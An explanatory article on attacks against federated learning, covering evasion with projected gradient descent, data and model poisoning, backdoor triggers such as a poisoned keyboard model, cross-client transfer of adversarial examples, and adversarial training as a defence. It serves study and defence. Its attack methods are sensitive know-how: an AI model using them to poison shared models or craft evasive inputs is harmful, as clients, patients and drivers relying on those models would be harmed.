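# Inference-time evasion and training-time poisoning in federated learning: which clients each attack affects and how far the damage spreads

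## What do clients share in federated learning, and where can an attacker step in?

In federated learning, many parties, called clients, train one machine-learning model together without pooling their data. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a global model and sends it back to the clients. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the term at Google. The work was designed with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but private and large in volume.

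In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data or the updates during training, and through them the model. In an evasion attack, the attacker distorts an input after training so that the unchanged model gets it wrong. Because clients train the model together but usually make predictions separately, evasion by itself changes only the predictions on the distorted inputs, while poisoning can affect every client through the global model. However, a distorted input sometimes fools other clients' models too, and the effect of poisoning sometimes fades or harms only some of the clients that receive the poisoned model.

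### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the clients that are eligible at that moment. A phone might qualify only when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current global model.
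3. Each of them trains that model on its own data.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round starts from the result.

Local training (step 3) is ordinary gradient descent. The client splits its data into small batches, and for each batch b it replaces the model's parameters w with w − η∇ℓ(w; b). The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on that batch, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to w, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The client may go through its whole dataset several times before it reports back.

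The rule by which the server combines the results is called aggregation. McMahan and colleagues proposed a weighted average, known as FedAvg:

wₜ₊₁ = Σ (nₖ / N) · wᵏₜ₊₁, summed over all clients k in Sₜ

The symbol t numbers the rounds, and Sₜ is the set of clients that the server selected in round t. wᵏₜ₊₁ stands for the parameters of client k after local training, and wₜ₊₁ for those of the new global model. nₖ is the number of training examples on client k, and N is the total number on all the selected clients, so the weights nₖ/N add up to 1. (The original pseudocode prints the sum over every client in the system. When only some take part, the weights have to add up to 1 over those.)

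Because the weights add up to 1, averaging the clients' models is equivalent to averaging their updates. If Δᵏ = wᵏₜ₊₁ − wₜ is the update of client k, the rule becomes wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σ (nₖ / N) · Δᵏ. For example, three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the smallest client's update raises a parameter by 2 and the other two leave it unchanged, the global parameter rises by 0.2. Averaging shrinks the client's contribution to a tenth, but that tenth still enters the global model that every client receives. A client can also counter the shrinking by inflating its update. Plain averaging does not check where an update came from, and the server cannot repeat the training to check because it never sees the data.

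A single client's weight depends on the size of the federation, and Avent and colleagues distinguish two typical settings. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, as with Google's Gboard keyboard. There are between a million and ten billion devices, and the server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part at most once. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals that want a shared model for medical images but cannot exchange patient records. Most of them take part in every round. If clients hold equal amounts of data, each has a weight of 0.001 in a round with 1,000 phones and 0.2 in a round with five hospitals. An attacker with one client may therefore have a negligible effect in a cross-device system but a very large one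 in a cross-silo system.

### Training together, predicting alone

None of the five steps makes predictions for users. In the cross-device workflow that Avent and colleagues describe, the models sent out during training are temporary, and phones do not use them for live predictions. When training ends, engineers pick a good candidate, compare it with the previous model on some devices, and then release it in stages so that they can withdraw it if problems appear. A poisoned update therefore harms keyboard users only once the model is released, and the harm can then reach phones that never took part in training.

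From that point each client works by itself. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) explains that in the ordinary, "horizontal" form of federated learning, where clients have the same kind of data about different people or things, every client stores a complete copy of the model and can predict without consulting anyone. In the "vertical" form, clients have different data about the same people and each stores only a part of the model, so they must predict together. Avent and colleagues find that inference, the use of a trained model on new inputs, stays largely the same whether the training was federated or not. In their account, the new openings for attack that federated learning creates are mostly at training time.

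For example, suppose every client holds the same toy classifier with parameters w = (1, −1). It scores an input x = (x₁, x₂) as w·x = x₁ − x₂, and assigns class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The input (3, 2) scores 1, so any client would assign it to class A. A client computes this from its own copy of w and the input, without involving other clients or sending a message to the server.

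### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen, and places evasion in the deployment stage. The attacker alters an input so that it still resembles the original but gets a different prediction. If the alteration stays within some small fixed limit, the result is called an adversarial example. For example, a few black and white stickers on a road sign can make a sign-recognition model misread it, though a driver still reads it correctly. Evasion doesn't change the model's parameters. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that people sometimes mistake evasion for data poisoning, since both involve tampering with data. The difference is that in poisoning, a model is trained on the tampered data, as would happen if a picture of the stickered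 sign were put in a car's training set with the wrong label.

An attacker can poison a client's training data or the update it sends to the server. In the first case, called data poisoning, the client still trains normally, but on data the attacker has changed. This doesn't require hacking. A keyboard model learns from what people type, using each next word as the label for the words before it, so someone who types the same false phrase a few hundred times has poisoned the data on that phone. In the second case, called model poisoning, a modified keyboard app, for example, could skip training and send the server whatever numbers its author chose.

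Data poisoning always results in an altered update, so Avent and colleagues treat it as a special case of model poisoning. The reverse is doubtful, because some updates may be impossible to produce by training on any data. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason model poisoning is the stronger attack. Avent and colleagues also conjectured that it is stronger, but knew of no formal proof. But they noted that many more clients may be open to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially among phones, where typing nonsense is easier than rewriting an app.

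Poisoning attacks also differ in their aim. Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. NIST describes an early example from outside federated learning, in which researchers filled spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate mail. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact and causes a chosen error only on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that works normally, except that it also opens for anyone wearing a polka-dot bow.

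According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data, to teach the model a trigger, and test data, to insert that trigger. That requirement is too strict for federated learning. Avent and colleagues describe "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is a feature that occurs naturally, such as a model that classifies every green car as a bird. Any client that comes across a green car then gets the wrong answer, even though nobody has tampered with the input. The choice of trigger therefore strongly influences which clients are affected. It can also blur the line between backdoors and untargeted poisoning, since a backdoor whose trigger is present in every input amounts to untargeted poisoning.

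(One trap in the vocabulary: a "targeted" poisoning attack is one with a narrow aim, such as a backdoor, but a "targeted" evasion attack is one that produces a particular wrong class, and not just any wrong class.)

An attacker could also take over the server or intercept messages on their way to it. An attacker who controls the server can change the global model at will, so the damage can reach every client that uses it. Most research concerns attackers who control only clients, where it is harder to tell how far the damage spreads.

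### What the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between and may, for instance, know the model and its parameters but not the training data.

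In federated learning, the server has to send clients the model before they can train it, so an ordinary participant already knows a good deal. According to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, an attacker who controls one client knows the parameters of the global model, the parameters of that client's locally trained model, and that client's data, but not other clients' data. This is grey-box knowledge under NIST's definition, but papers on federated learning normally call it white-box, meaning that the attacker can read the model's parameters. The looser usage makes sense for evasion, because the attacker needs the parameters to work out which small change to an input will do the most damage.

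Avent and colleagues point out, however, that a phone used in a single round midway through training has seen only that round's model, which has since changed. They call this "stale" white-box access. To keep up with the current version, an attacker would need a pool of devices large enough that at least one is likely to be selected.

Surveys differ on who carries out evasion attacks. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) classes evasion as the work of outsiders, whereas Nguyen and colleagues name the client as the attacker. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), malicious clients poison training and later craft adversarial inputs. These accounts are compatible, because evasion requires only that the attacker can give a model an input, which an outsider can do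 without joining the federation. Being a client gives an attacker more knowledge, but that advantage may be small once the model is in use. As *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out, end users of the deployed service can also become attackers, and they have access to the final model.

Unlike evasion, poisoning requires the attacker to influence the training of at least one client, either by controlling that client or by feeding it bad data.

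### Compromised clients, corrupted models and wrong predictions

The number of clients an attack affects can mean the number the attacker controls, the number that hold a corrupted model, or the number that get wrong predictions, and these numbers can differ greatly. A compromised client is one that the attacker controls, wholly or in part. An affected client is one whose predictions the attack changes, whether or not the attacker controls it.

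Suppose three clients share the toy classifier and an attacker has compromised client 1. The attacker uses poisoning to change the global parameters from (1, −1) to (1, −2), so all three clients now hold a corrupted model. Client 2 receives the input (3, 2), which used to score 1 and now scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the prediction flips from A to B. Client 3 sees only inputs like (5, 2), which used to score 3 and now scores 1. Its predictions are still A, so client 3 is unaffected even though its model is corrupted. Client 1 may also be unaffected, since the attacker can discard the corrupted model and keep an older copy.

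Now suppose the attacker does nothing except change client 2's input from (3, 2) to (2.4, 2.6). The score is −0.2 and the prediction is again B. No clients are compromised and no models are corrupted, and only client 2 is affected, on this one input. With a backdoor, every client holds a corrupted model, but predictions go wrong only when a client receives an input with the trigger.

The distinction matters for reading experiments because a single accuracy figure for the whole system does not show how many clients are affected. For example, an attack might lower average accuracy from 90% to 81% across ten clients with equally many test inputs. Every client may have lost nine points, or one client may now get every prediction wrong while the other nine have lost no accuracy.

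## What does distorting one client's inputs change, and for whom?

An evasion attack adjusts the input to raise the model's loss, without changing the parameters that local training adjusts to lower it.

### How an attacker finds the distortion

The best-known method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack models and to train sturdier ones. The attacker starts from an input x whose correct label is y, and chooses a limit ε on how far any coordinate may move. In an image, a coordinate is the brightness of one colour in one pixel. The attacker then repeats three operations:

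1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign at each coordinate shows whether raising or lowering that coordinate increases the loss.
2. Move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
3. If a coordinate is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.

As a formula:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w; x⁽ⁱ⁾, y)) )

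Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the input after i steps, Π is the projection, and ℓ and w are the loss and the parameters, as before. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly confusing name. It refers to descending the negative of the loss.)

The toy classifier from earlier has w = (1, −1). A client receives x = (0.6, 0.5), which belongs to class A and scores 0.1. A common loss for an input of class A is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. Its gradient with respect to x is −w/(1 + eˢ), or about (−0.475, 0.475). To increase the loss, the attacker lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. With the limit and step size both set to 0.1, the result is (0.5, 0.6), which scores −0.1, so the label flips to B.

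Smaller steps produce the same final input. With a step of 0.04, the input moves to (0.56, 0.54), where the score is still positive at 0.02, and then to (0.52, 0.58), where it is −0.06. A third step would overshoot to (0.48, 0.62), and the projection returns the input to (0.5, 0.6). None of these steps changes w from (1, −1), so any other client that receives the original input (0.6, 0.5) still gets a score of 0.1 and the label A.

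*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that for a linear model like this one, the worst possible distortion within the limit is a single signed step of the full size ε. This step shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The shift is small because there are only two coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and if each had a weight of 1 or −1, the same limit would allow a shift of about 307. Random noise of the same size would do far less, because its effects on the score would mostly cancel out. In one of the paper's experiments, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.25, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on distorted ones.

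Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient changes with the input, and several small steps usually do more damage than one large step. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst distortion. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were very similar, so they conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better.

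Attacks of this kind often reduce the accuracy of undefended image classifiers to zero, according to Avent and colleagues. Defences help only partly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack therefore turns a right answer into a wrong one for about 18% of the images.

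These figures assume that the attacker distorts every test input, but in a deployed system the attacker may reach very few. If the attacker distorts 10 of a client's 1,000 inputs, that client's accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. Average accuracy across 100 clients of the same size then falls by at most 0.01 points, which is too small to notice.

### Why other clients' predictions stay the same

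Suppose that client 2 receives a distorted input, while client 3 classifies an ordinary input of its own. Client 3's prediction will be the same as without the attack if four conditions hold:

1. The parameters are fixed at inference, so making a prediction does not change the model.
2. Each client makes its predictions locally, from its own input alone.
3. The distorted input reaches only client 2.
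4. No client later trains on the distorted input.

The argument is simple. Client 3's prediction depends on the parameters and on client 3's input, and under these conditions the attack changes neither.

Fixed parameters and local prediction are normal in horizontal federated learning. The other two conditions depend on the application and on what the attacker does with the input, and federated learning does not enforce them.

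### When the conditions fail

Some models do change while in use. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to the inputs it receives so that it can cope with data unlike its training data. One way is to rescale the model's internal values by their average over a batch of inputs. Suppose a toy version subtracts the batch's average score from every score, then puts positive results in class A and negative results in class B. If three inputs score 1, −1 and 0.3, the average is 0.1, and the third input ends up at 0.2, in class A. If an attacker distorts the first input so that it scores 4, the average rises to 1.1 and the third input ends up at −0.8, in class B, even though the attacker did not alter it.

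The same thing happens in real models. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) tested batches of 200 images, 10 of them malicious. On ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially degraded photographs, targeted attacks on images the attacker had not altered in the same batch succeeded more than 92% of the time. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) treats such attacks as poisoning, because the distorted inputs change a model that other people are using. That seems right, even though the attack happens after ordinary training. If an adapting model runs on one phone, the damage can spread to that phone's other inputs but not to other phones, unless the phone shares what its model has learned. Damage can also reach other clients if several of them send their inputs to the same adapting model.

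A model can also change during use because training is still going on. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning*, point out that clients can start using a federated model before training has converged. This does not undermine containment, because the parameters don't change in response to the inputs that the model classifies. Continued training may even hinder the attacker, since a distortion that works on this week's model may fail on next week's.

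The model does not have to run locally for the damage to stay with one client. If phones sent their inputs to a company's server and the server handled each input separately, distorting one input would not change the answers to the others. The damage can spread when several clients contribute to the same prediction. In vertical federated learning, for example, one client's distorted data can change a result that the others rely on.

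An attacker can send the same distorted input to many clients. If client 3 has the same toy model and also receives (0.5, 0.6), it will also answer B. Clients with somewhat different models may make the same mistake, depending on how well the distortion transfers. A spammer can send one specially worded message to thousands of mailboxes, and every car that passes a stop sign with stickers on it can see the stickers. Evasion can therefore affect many clients, but it changes only the answers that clients give to the distorted input when they receive it.

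A distorted input may also end up in the training data. Avent and colleagues mention that messaging and photo apps often store the data for federated training already, because they have to keep people's messages and photos anyway. If a client trains on a distorted photo with the wrong label, the evasion attack becomes data poisoning, and the effect can reach other clients through the global model. If the label is correct, the photo could even help. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

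### The attack lasts only as long as the distortion

Even against a single client, an evasion attacker must distort every input whose prediction they want to change. The attack doesn't damage the model, so the toy client answers A again if it receives (0.6, 0.5) without the distortion, and its model doesn't need to be repaired or replaced.

The attack is unusually easy in the toy model because the same distortion lowers every input's score by 0.2. But it flips the prediction only for inputs that scored between 0 and 0.2. The input (3, 2), which scores 1, would need a shift of more than 0.5 in each coordinate. In a neural network, the best direction for the distortion varies between inputs, so the attacker normally has to run PGD again for each new image.

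The attacker does not always have to be present. Abad and colleagues note that some evasion attacks place the distortion in the physical world, for example to evade face detection. A sticker on a road sign can keep working for months without further effort, until somebody removes it, but it doesn't affect cars that take another road.

### Harm to people outside the federation

A single wrong prediction can do lasting harm if someone acts on it. When the client is a hospital or a bank, most of the people its decisions affect are not clients. Suppose someone distorts a patient's scan so that a hospital's model misses a tumour. The other hospitals' predictions are unaffected, and the model may well read the patient's next scan correctly, but by then the patient may have lost months of treatment. The number of affected clients is a poor measure of this kind of harm, since one client may be a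 single phone or a hospital with thousands of patients.

The losses can also fall on another member of the federation. A fraudster might adjust the details of a payment until one bank's jointly trained screening model lets it through. If the money was stolen from a customer of a second bank in the federation, that bank may have to bear some of the loss from the payment. Its own model still produces the same outputs, so it is not an affected client in the sense used here. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues give more everyday examples, in which attackers evade federated spam filters or recommendation systems and cause financial or operational harm.

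Distorting a vehicle's inputs can physically endanger people who have nothing to do with the federation that trained the model. The OECD's summary of NIST's report lists stop signs misread as speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles made to swerve into oncoming lanes.

Defending against distorted inputs can reduce accuracy even for clients that never receive one. The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. In a federated system this changes the global model, so the side effects reach every client. Bunzel found that defended CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than undefended models of the same or a similar design. Those models were trained centrally, and the loss of accuracy could be different in a federation. Avent and colleagues expected adversarial training to be harder in a federation,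 partly because a phone may use each training example only a few times, and partly because generating adversarial examples takes a lot of computation.

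## Can inputs crafted on one client's model fool other clients?

Under FedAvg, inputs crafted on one client's model can fool other clients because all clients use the same parameters. In the toy example, PGD changed (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.6), which the model with w = (1, −1) puts in class B instead of class A. An attacker in the federation can run PGD on their own copy of the model and send the result to any other client, whose copy makes the same mistake.

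Kim, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call this an internal evasion attack. In their example, the clients have jointly trained a spam filter. One of them rewords a message until it passes their own filter, then mails it to the others. The server has little chance of noticing, since the attacker can train honestly and craft the message offline once training is over. (An outsider without the model would have to practise on a substitute, which usually works less well.)

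The attacker still has to deliver the input to other clients, and federated learning doesn't help because clients exchange model updates, not inputs. Delivery can be easy, as with email, but a hospital normally has no way to put a scan into another hospital's system. Experiments on internal evasion skip this step, so they show which clients an input would fool if it reached them.

### A first measurement with 40 clients

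Kim and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to measure internal evasion. They divided each of three datasets unevenly among 40 clients. The datasets were CIFAR-10, a collection of real and fake news articles, and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that they sorted into 16 classes by whether the person was smiling, was male, wore glasses, and wore a hat. Every client attacked every other client with ten-step PGD.

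They compared FedAvg with local training and with FedEM. In local training, each client learns from its own data and shares nothing. FedEM is a form of personalised federated learning, in which clients train together but end up with somewhat different models. *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions* (Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedEM for clients whose data differ too much for one model to suit them all.

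FedEM trains several shared models, called components. Each client predicts with its own weighted average of their outputs. With the three components that Kim and colleagues used, client k's prediction for an input x is

hₖ(x) = πₖ₁·h₁(x) + πₖ₂·h₂(x) + πₖ₃·h₃(x)

All clients share the components h₁, h₂ and h₃, but each client has its own weights π, which add up to 1. To find its weights, a client checks how well each component predicts the label of each training example, and divides the example among the components accordingly. A component's weight is its average share of the client's examples. The client then trains each component on its share, and the server averages the clients' versions of each component. If h₁ classifies animals well, a client with mostly animal photos will give it a large weight.

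The table shows the average accuracy on ordinary inputs, followed by the accuracy on adversarial examples from other clients.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% / 0% | 78% / 0% | 61% / 0% |
| Local | 38% / 33% | 61% / 37% | 79% / 23% |
| FedEM | 76% / 13% | 81% / 13% | 76% / 26% |

On CIFAR-10, the more the clients share, the more accurate their models are on ordinary photos, and the more easily inputs crafted on one client's model fool the others. Local training looks robust mainly because its models differ so much from one another and classify only 38% of photos correctly, which leaves few correct predictions for an attack to change.

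The trade-off is weaker on the other datasets. FedEM beat FedAvg on both measures for CelebA and fake news, and on fake news even local training beat FedAvg on both. When clients' data differ greatly, a single shared model can be both less accurate and easier to attack. But personalisation helped little on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photos in 100 classes, where accuracy under internal attack was 1% with FedAvg, 3% with FedEM and 4% with local training.

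The two figures in each cell also come from different data. Kim and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the victim's data but made the adversarial examples from the attacker's. If the attacker has mostly pictures of ships and the victim rarely sees one, the victim's model might misclassify the ships even without any distortion. Some of FedEM's drop from 76% to 13% may therefore not be caused by the attack. FedAvg's drop to zero is more likely to be, since an attack on an identical model should succeed nearly every time.

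*Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) introduced a cleaner measure, the transfer rate. It considers only the inputs that both models classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the attacker's model after it, and it is the share of these that also fool the victim's model.

### When two models make the same mistake

Suppose three clients have personalised versions of the toy model. The attacker, client 1, still has w = (1, −1), while client 2 has (1.1, −1) and client 3 has (1.5, −1). All three models put the original input (0.6, 0.5) in class A. The attacker's distorted input (0.5, 0.6) scores −0.05 on client 2's model and 0.15 on client 3's, so it fools client 2's model but not client 3's.

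Researchers have two common ways to predict whether an attack will transfer between two models. One is gradient alignment, which *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives from a linear approximation of the loss. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the same gradient on the attacker's model. If the distortion may have a total length of ε, the attacker moves the input by that distance along ĝ. The victim's loss then rises by approximately

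ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and θ is the angle between the two gradients. As *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) points out, the rise is greatest when the attacker has the victim's own model, because θ is then zero. At an angle of 60 degrees the rise is half as large. It also depends on ‖g‖, which measures how sensitive the victim's model is to changes in the input.

Whether an attack transfers depends on the original input's score on the other client's model as well as on how closely the two clients' gradients align. In the toy example, the gradients of clients 1 and 3 are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.98, but the attack fails on client 3 because the original input scored higher on its model. If the attacker may move each coordinate by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the input becomes (0.4, 0.7), which scores −0.1 on client 3's model and fools it too.

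The other measure, inter-boundary distance, takes this into account. It comes from *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) and is the difference between how far an ordinary input must move in the direction of the attack before one model changes its answer and how far it must move before the other does. In the toy example, client 1's model changes its answer at 0.07 and client 3's at 0.23, so the inter-boundary distance is 0.16. A limit of 0.1 per coordinate allows a total movement of 0.14, which is enough to change the answer of client 1's model but not client 3's.

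On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues measured the distance between two clients' decision boundaries in the direction of the attack. The average was 0 for FedAvg, 4.48 for FedEM and 24.0 for local training. Their attack could move an input by at most 4.5, so the average distance was about equal to this limit for FedEM and more than five times the limit for local training. The FedEM distances varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.81, so some pairs of clients must have had almost the same boundary.

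Their alignment figures follow the same order: 0 for FedAvg, 0.78 for FedEM and 1.31 for local training. On their scale 0 means perfectly aligned, so the figures are not cosines. If they are angles in radians, they equal about 0, 45 and 75 degrees.

An attack can transfer between models even when their gradients are poorly aligned. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared several image classifiers whose gradients were almost at right angles to each other. Untargeted adversarial examples transferred between them, although under the linear approximation an attack on one should hardly affect the others.

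### A theorem about clients with different data

If clients differ because their data differ, transfer should be predictable from the data. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, try to prove such a connection. They study FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalizes each client's model for moving away from the global model during local training. The penalty is (μ/2)·‖w − wₜ‖², where w is the client's model, wₜ is the global model, and μ sets the penalty's strength.

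They measure transfer by the difference between the attacker's loss and the victim's loss on the same adversarial example x′. A small difference is supposed to mean that the attack transfers well. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem they print is

|ℓ(w_A; x′) − ℓ(w_V; x′)| ≤ L·η·‖Σ (p_V(c) − p_A(c))‖ + Σ bʲ·Gⱼ

The subscripts A and V stand for attacker and victim, and p(c) is the share of a client's data that belongs to class c. L limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters, and η is the learning rate. The first sum runs over all classes. The second runs over the m steps of local training, where j counts back from the last step (j = 0) to the first (j = m − 1), and Gⱼ is the largest gradient at that step.

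The proof has three steps:

1. The difference in loss is at most L times the distance between the two models' parameters.
2. At the start of a round this distance is zero, because both clients have just received the same global model.
3. Each local training step multiplies the existing distance by at most b, and adds an amount that depends on how much the two clients' class shares differ.

The argument is sensible, but the printed formula has two errors. The first is that it adds up the signed differences between two clients' class shares. Each client's shares add up to 1, so these differences always add up to 0, and the term that should measure the difference in data is zero for every pair of clients. For example, if the attacker has 70% cats and 30% dogs and the victim has 20% cats and 80% dogs, the differences are −0.5 and 0.5. Adding up the absolute differences fixes this and gives 1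 in the example. Xiong and colleagues use absolute differences in their experiments, so this is probably what they meant.

The second error is the plus sign. In the derivation, the difference in data is multiplied by the sum over training steps, but the final formula adds the two. With both corrections, the bound becomes

L · η · Σ |p_V(c) − p_A(c)| · Σ bʲ·Gⱼ

If two clients have the same class shares, this is zero. That is unrealistic, because in real training clients with similar data still see different examples. The proof also assumes that a given class looks the same to every client, so it covers a client that has more cat photos than another, but not one whose cat photos were all taken at night.

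Even the corrected theorem does not show that different data protect a client. It gives an upper bound on the difference in losses, which is small when the data are similar but large when they differ, so clients with different data may have losses that are far apart or identical. The bound can also be too loose to be useful, because it multiplies the contributions from earlier training steps by powers of b = 1 − ημ + ηγ, where γ limits how fast the gradient can change. If b is 1.1, the contribution from the first of 100 steps is multiplied by more than 12,000.

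The definition of transfer is also flawed because a difference in loss does not show which model did worse. On the distorted input (0.5, 0.6), the attacker's toy model has a loss of 0.74 and client 3's has a loss of 0.62. A fourth client with w = (5, −5) would have a loss of 0.97. By this definition, the attack transfers better to client 3 than to client 4 because 0.62 is closer to 0.74, even though client 3 gives the right answer and client 4 is fooled.

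### What happened when the theorem's authors tested it

Xiong and colleagues trained image classifiers with 10 or 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In some runs all clients had similar data, and in others the mix of classes varied between clients. They used four gradient-based attacks, each of which ran for 100 steps and could change pixel values by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

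The results supported the theorem's general idea. The more two clients' class shares differed, the larger the difference in loss tended to be. The rank correlation was above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other (0 means no consistent trend and 1 means a perfect one). Attacks also succeeded less often when the two models' parameters were further apart.

This made hardly any difference to the victims. Without a defence, accuracy under attack was below 1% for both datasets, both network designs and all four attacks, even when the clients had different data. A correlation can exist even when nearly all attacks succeed, because a difference between one victim's loss of 5 and another's loss of 9 counts towards it even though both models are wrong.

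This is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, even though their FedEM clients kept 13% accuracy under attack, because the clients in the 2026 experiments are more like the FedAvg clients of 2023. In FedProx, all clients return to the same global model at the start of every round. When the clients' data differed, they then made three passes over their own data while the penalty pulled their models back towards the global model, so the models could diverge only a little. Kim and colleagues also gave their FedAvg clients very different data, and accuracy under attack was still 0%. Different data seem to help only if the training method lets the clients keep different models.

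Kim and colleagues found that the longer clients continued training a FedAvg model on their own data, the less often internal attacks succeeded. Eventually the clients' accuracy on ordinary inputs fell because their models overfitted their small datasets.

The 2026 attacks were probably stronger too. They took 100 steps instead of ten, and three of the four used techniques meant to improve transfer. Those techniques can't be the whole explanation, since the fourth, a basic iterative attack, did just as well. Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy with FedEM fell as the number of steps increased, so 13% was not the worst an attacker could do. The limits on how far each attack could alter an image are harder to compare. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the 2026 limit allows a total change of about 1.7, less than the 4.5 allowed in 2023. But many networks use pixel values divided by their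 standard deviation, and a change of 4.5 measured that way would be only about 1 on the 0-to-1 scale. Neither team tried its attack on the other's system, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

FedEM may also be easier to attack than the 13% suggests. Every participant receives all three components, so an attacker knows the victim's whole model except for three weights that add up to 1. In the main experiment, attackers used their own weights, but they could instead look for a distortion that works with many different weights. Kim and colleagues tried something similar by averaging the distortions from up to three cooperating attackers with different kinds of data, and FedEM did worse as the number of attackers rose. A single attacker might be able to do the same, since they already have all the components.

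Models can also have the same weaknesses without sharing any parameters. Li and colleagues trained two federated models separately on CIFAR-10, then attacked one with examples made on the other using ten-step PGD. The transfer rate was 99.8% with ResNet50, a large image network, and 76% with a smaller network. In these experiments, the clients had similar data and both models had the same design.

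Varying the models' design may therefore be more effective than relying on differences in data. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) varied the network architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule as well as the data. Ensembles of these models were up to about 40 percentage points more accurate under one strong transfer attack. But ordinary FedAvg can't average networks with different architectures, so clients with different architectures need another way to train together.

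### Training on adversarial examples

According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), federated learning increases the need for defences against attackers who can read the model. Adversarial training, the usual defence, replaces the ordinary training goal with

minimise over w: the average of [ max ℓ(w; x + δ, y) over all allowed distortions δ ]

In a federation, each client runs PGD on some of its own training examples and trains on the results with the correct labels.

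Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, were the first to try adversarial training in a federation. With 51 clients on CIFAR-10, the global model correctly classified 70.3% of ordinary images and 35.6% of adversarial ones, slightly below a centrally trained model's 75.2% and 38.6%. Training was harder on a more realistic dataset of handwritten characters, divided among 3,500 users. With three clients in each round, it failed to converge when half or all of their examples were adversarial. It did converge when the adversarial share started at 10% and increased to 80% after 200 rounds. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 33.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Some of that robustness disappeared under a more thorough attack with 100 steps and 40 restarts. Clients with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to be more robust.

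Against a fellow client, adversarial training has an obvious weakness: the attacker also receives the improved model and can run PGD on that. Kim and colleagues tested federated adversarial training, or FAT, against both kinds of attacker. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 2% to 77% when the attacker was an outsider with a separately trained, undefended model, but only from 0% to 30% when the attacker was a client. On fake news it stayed at 0% against clients. (A malicious client can also try to undo the defence during training, as *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes.)

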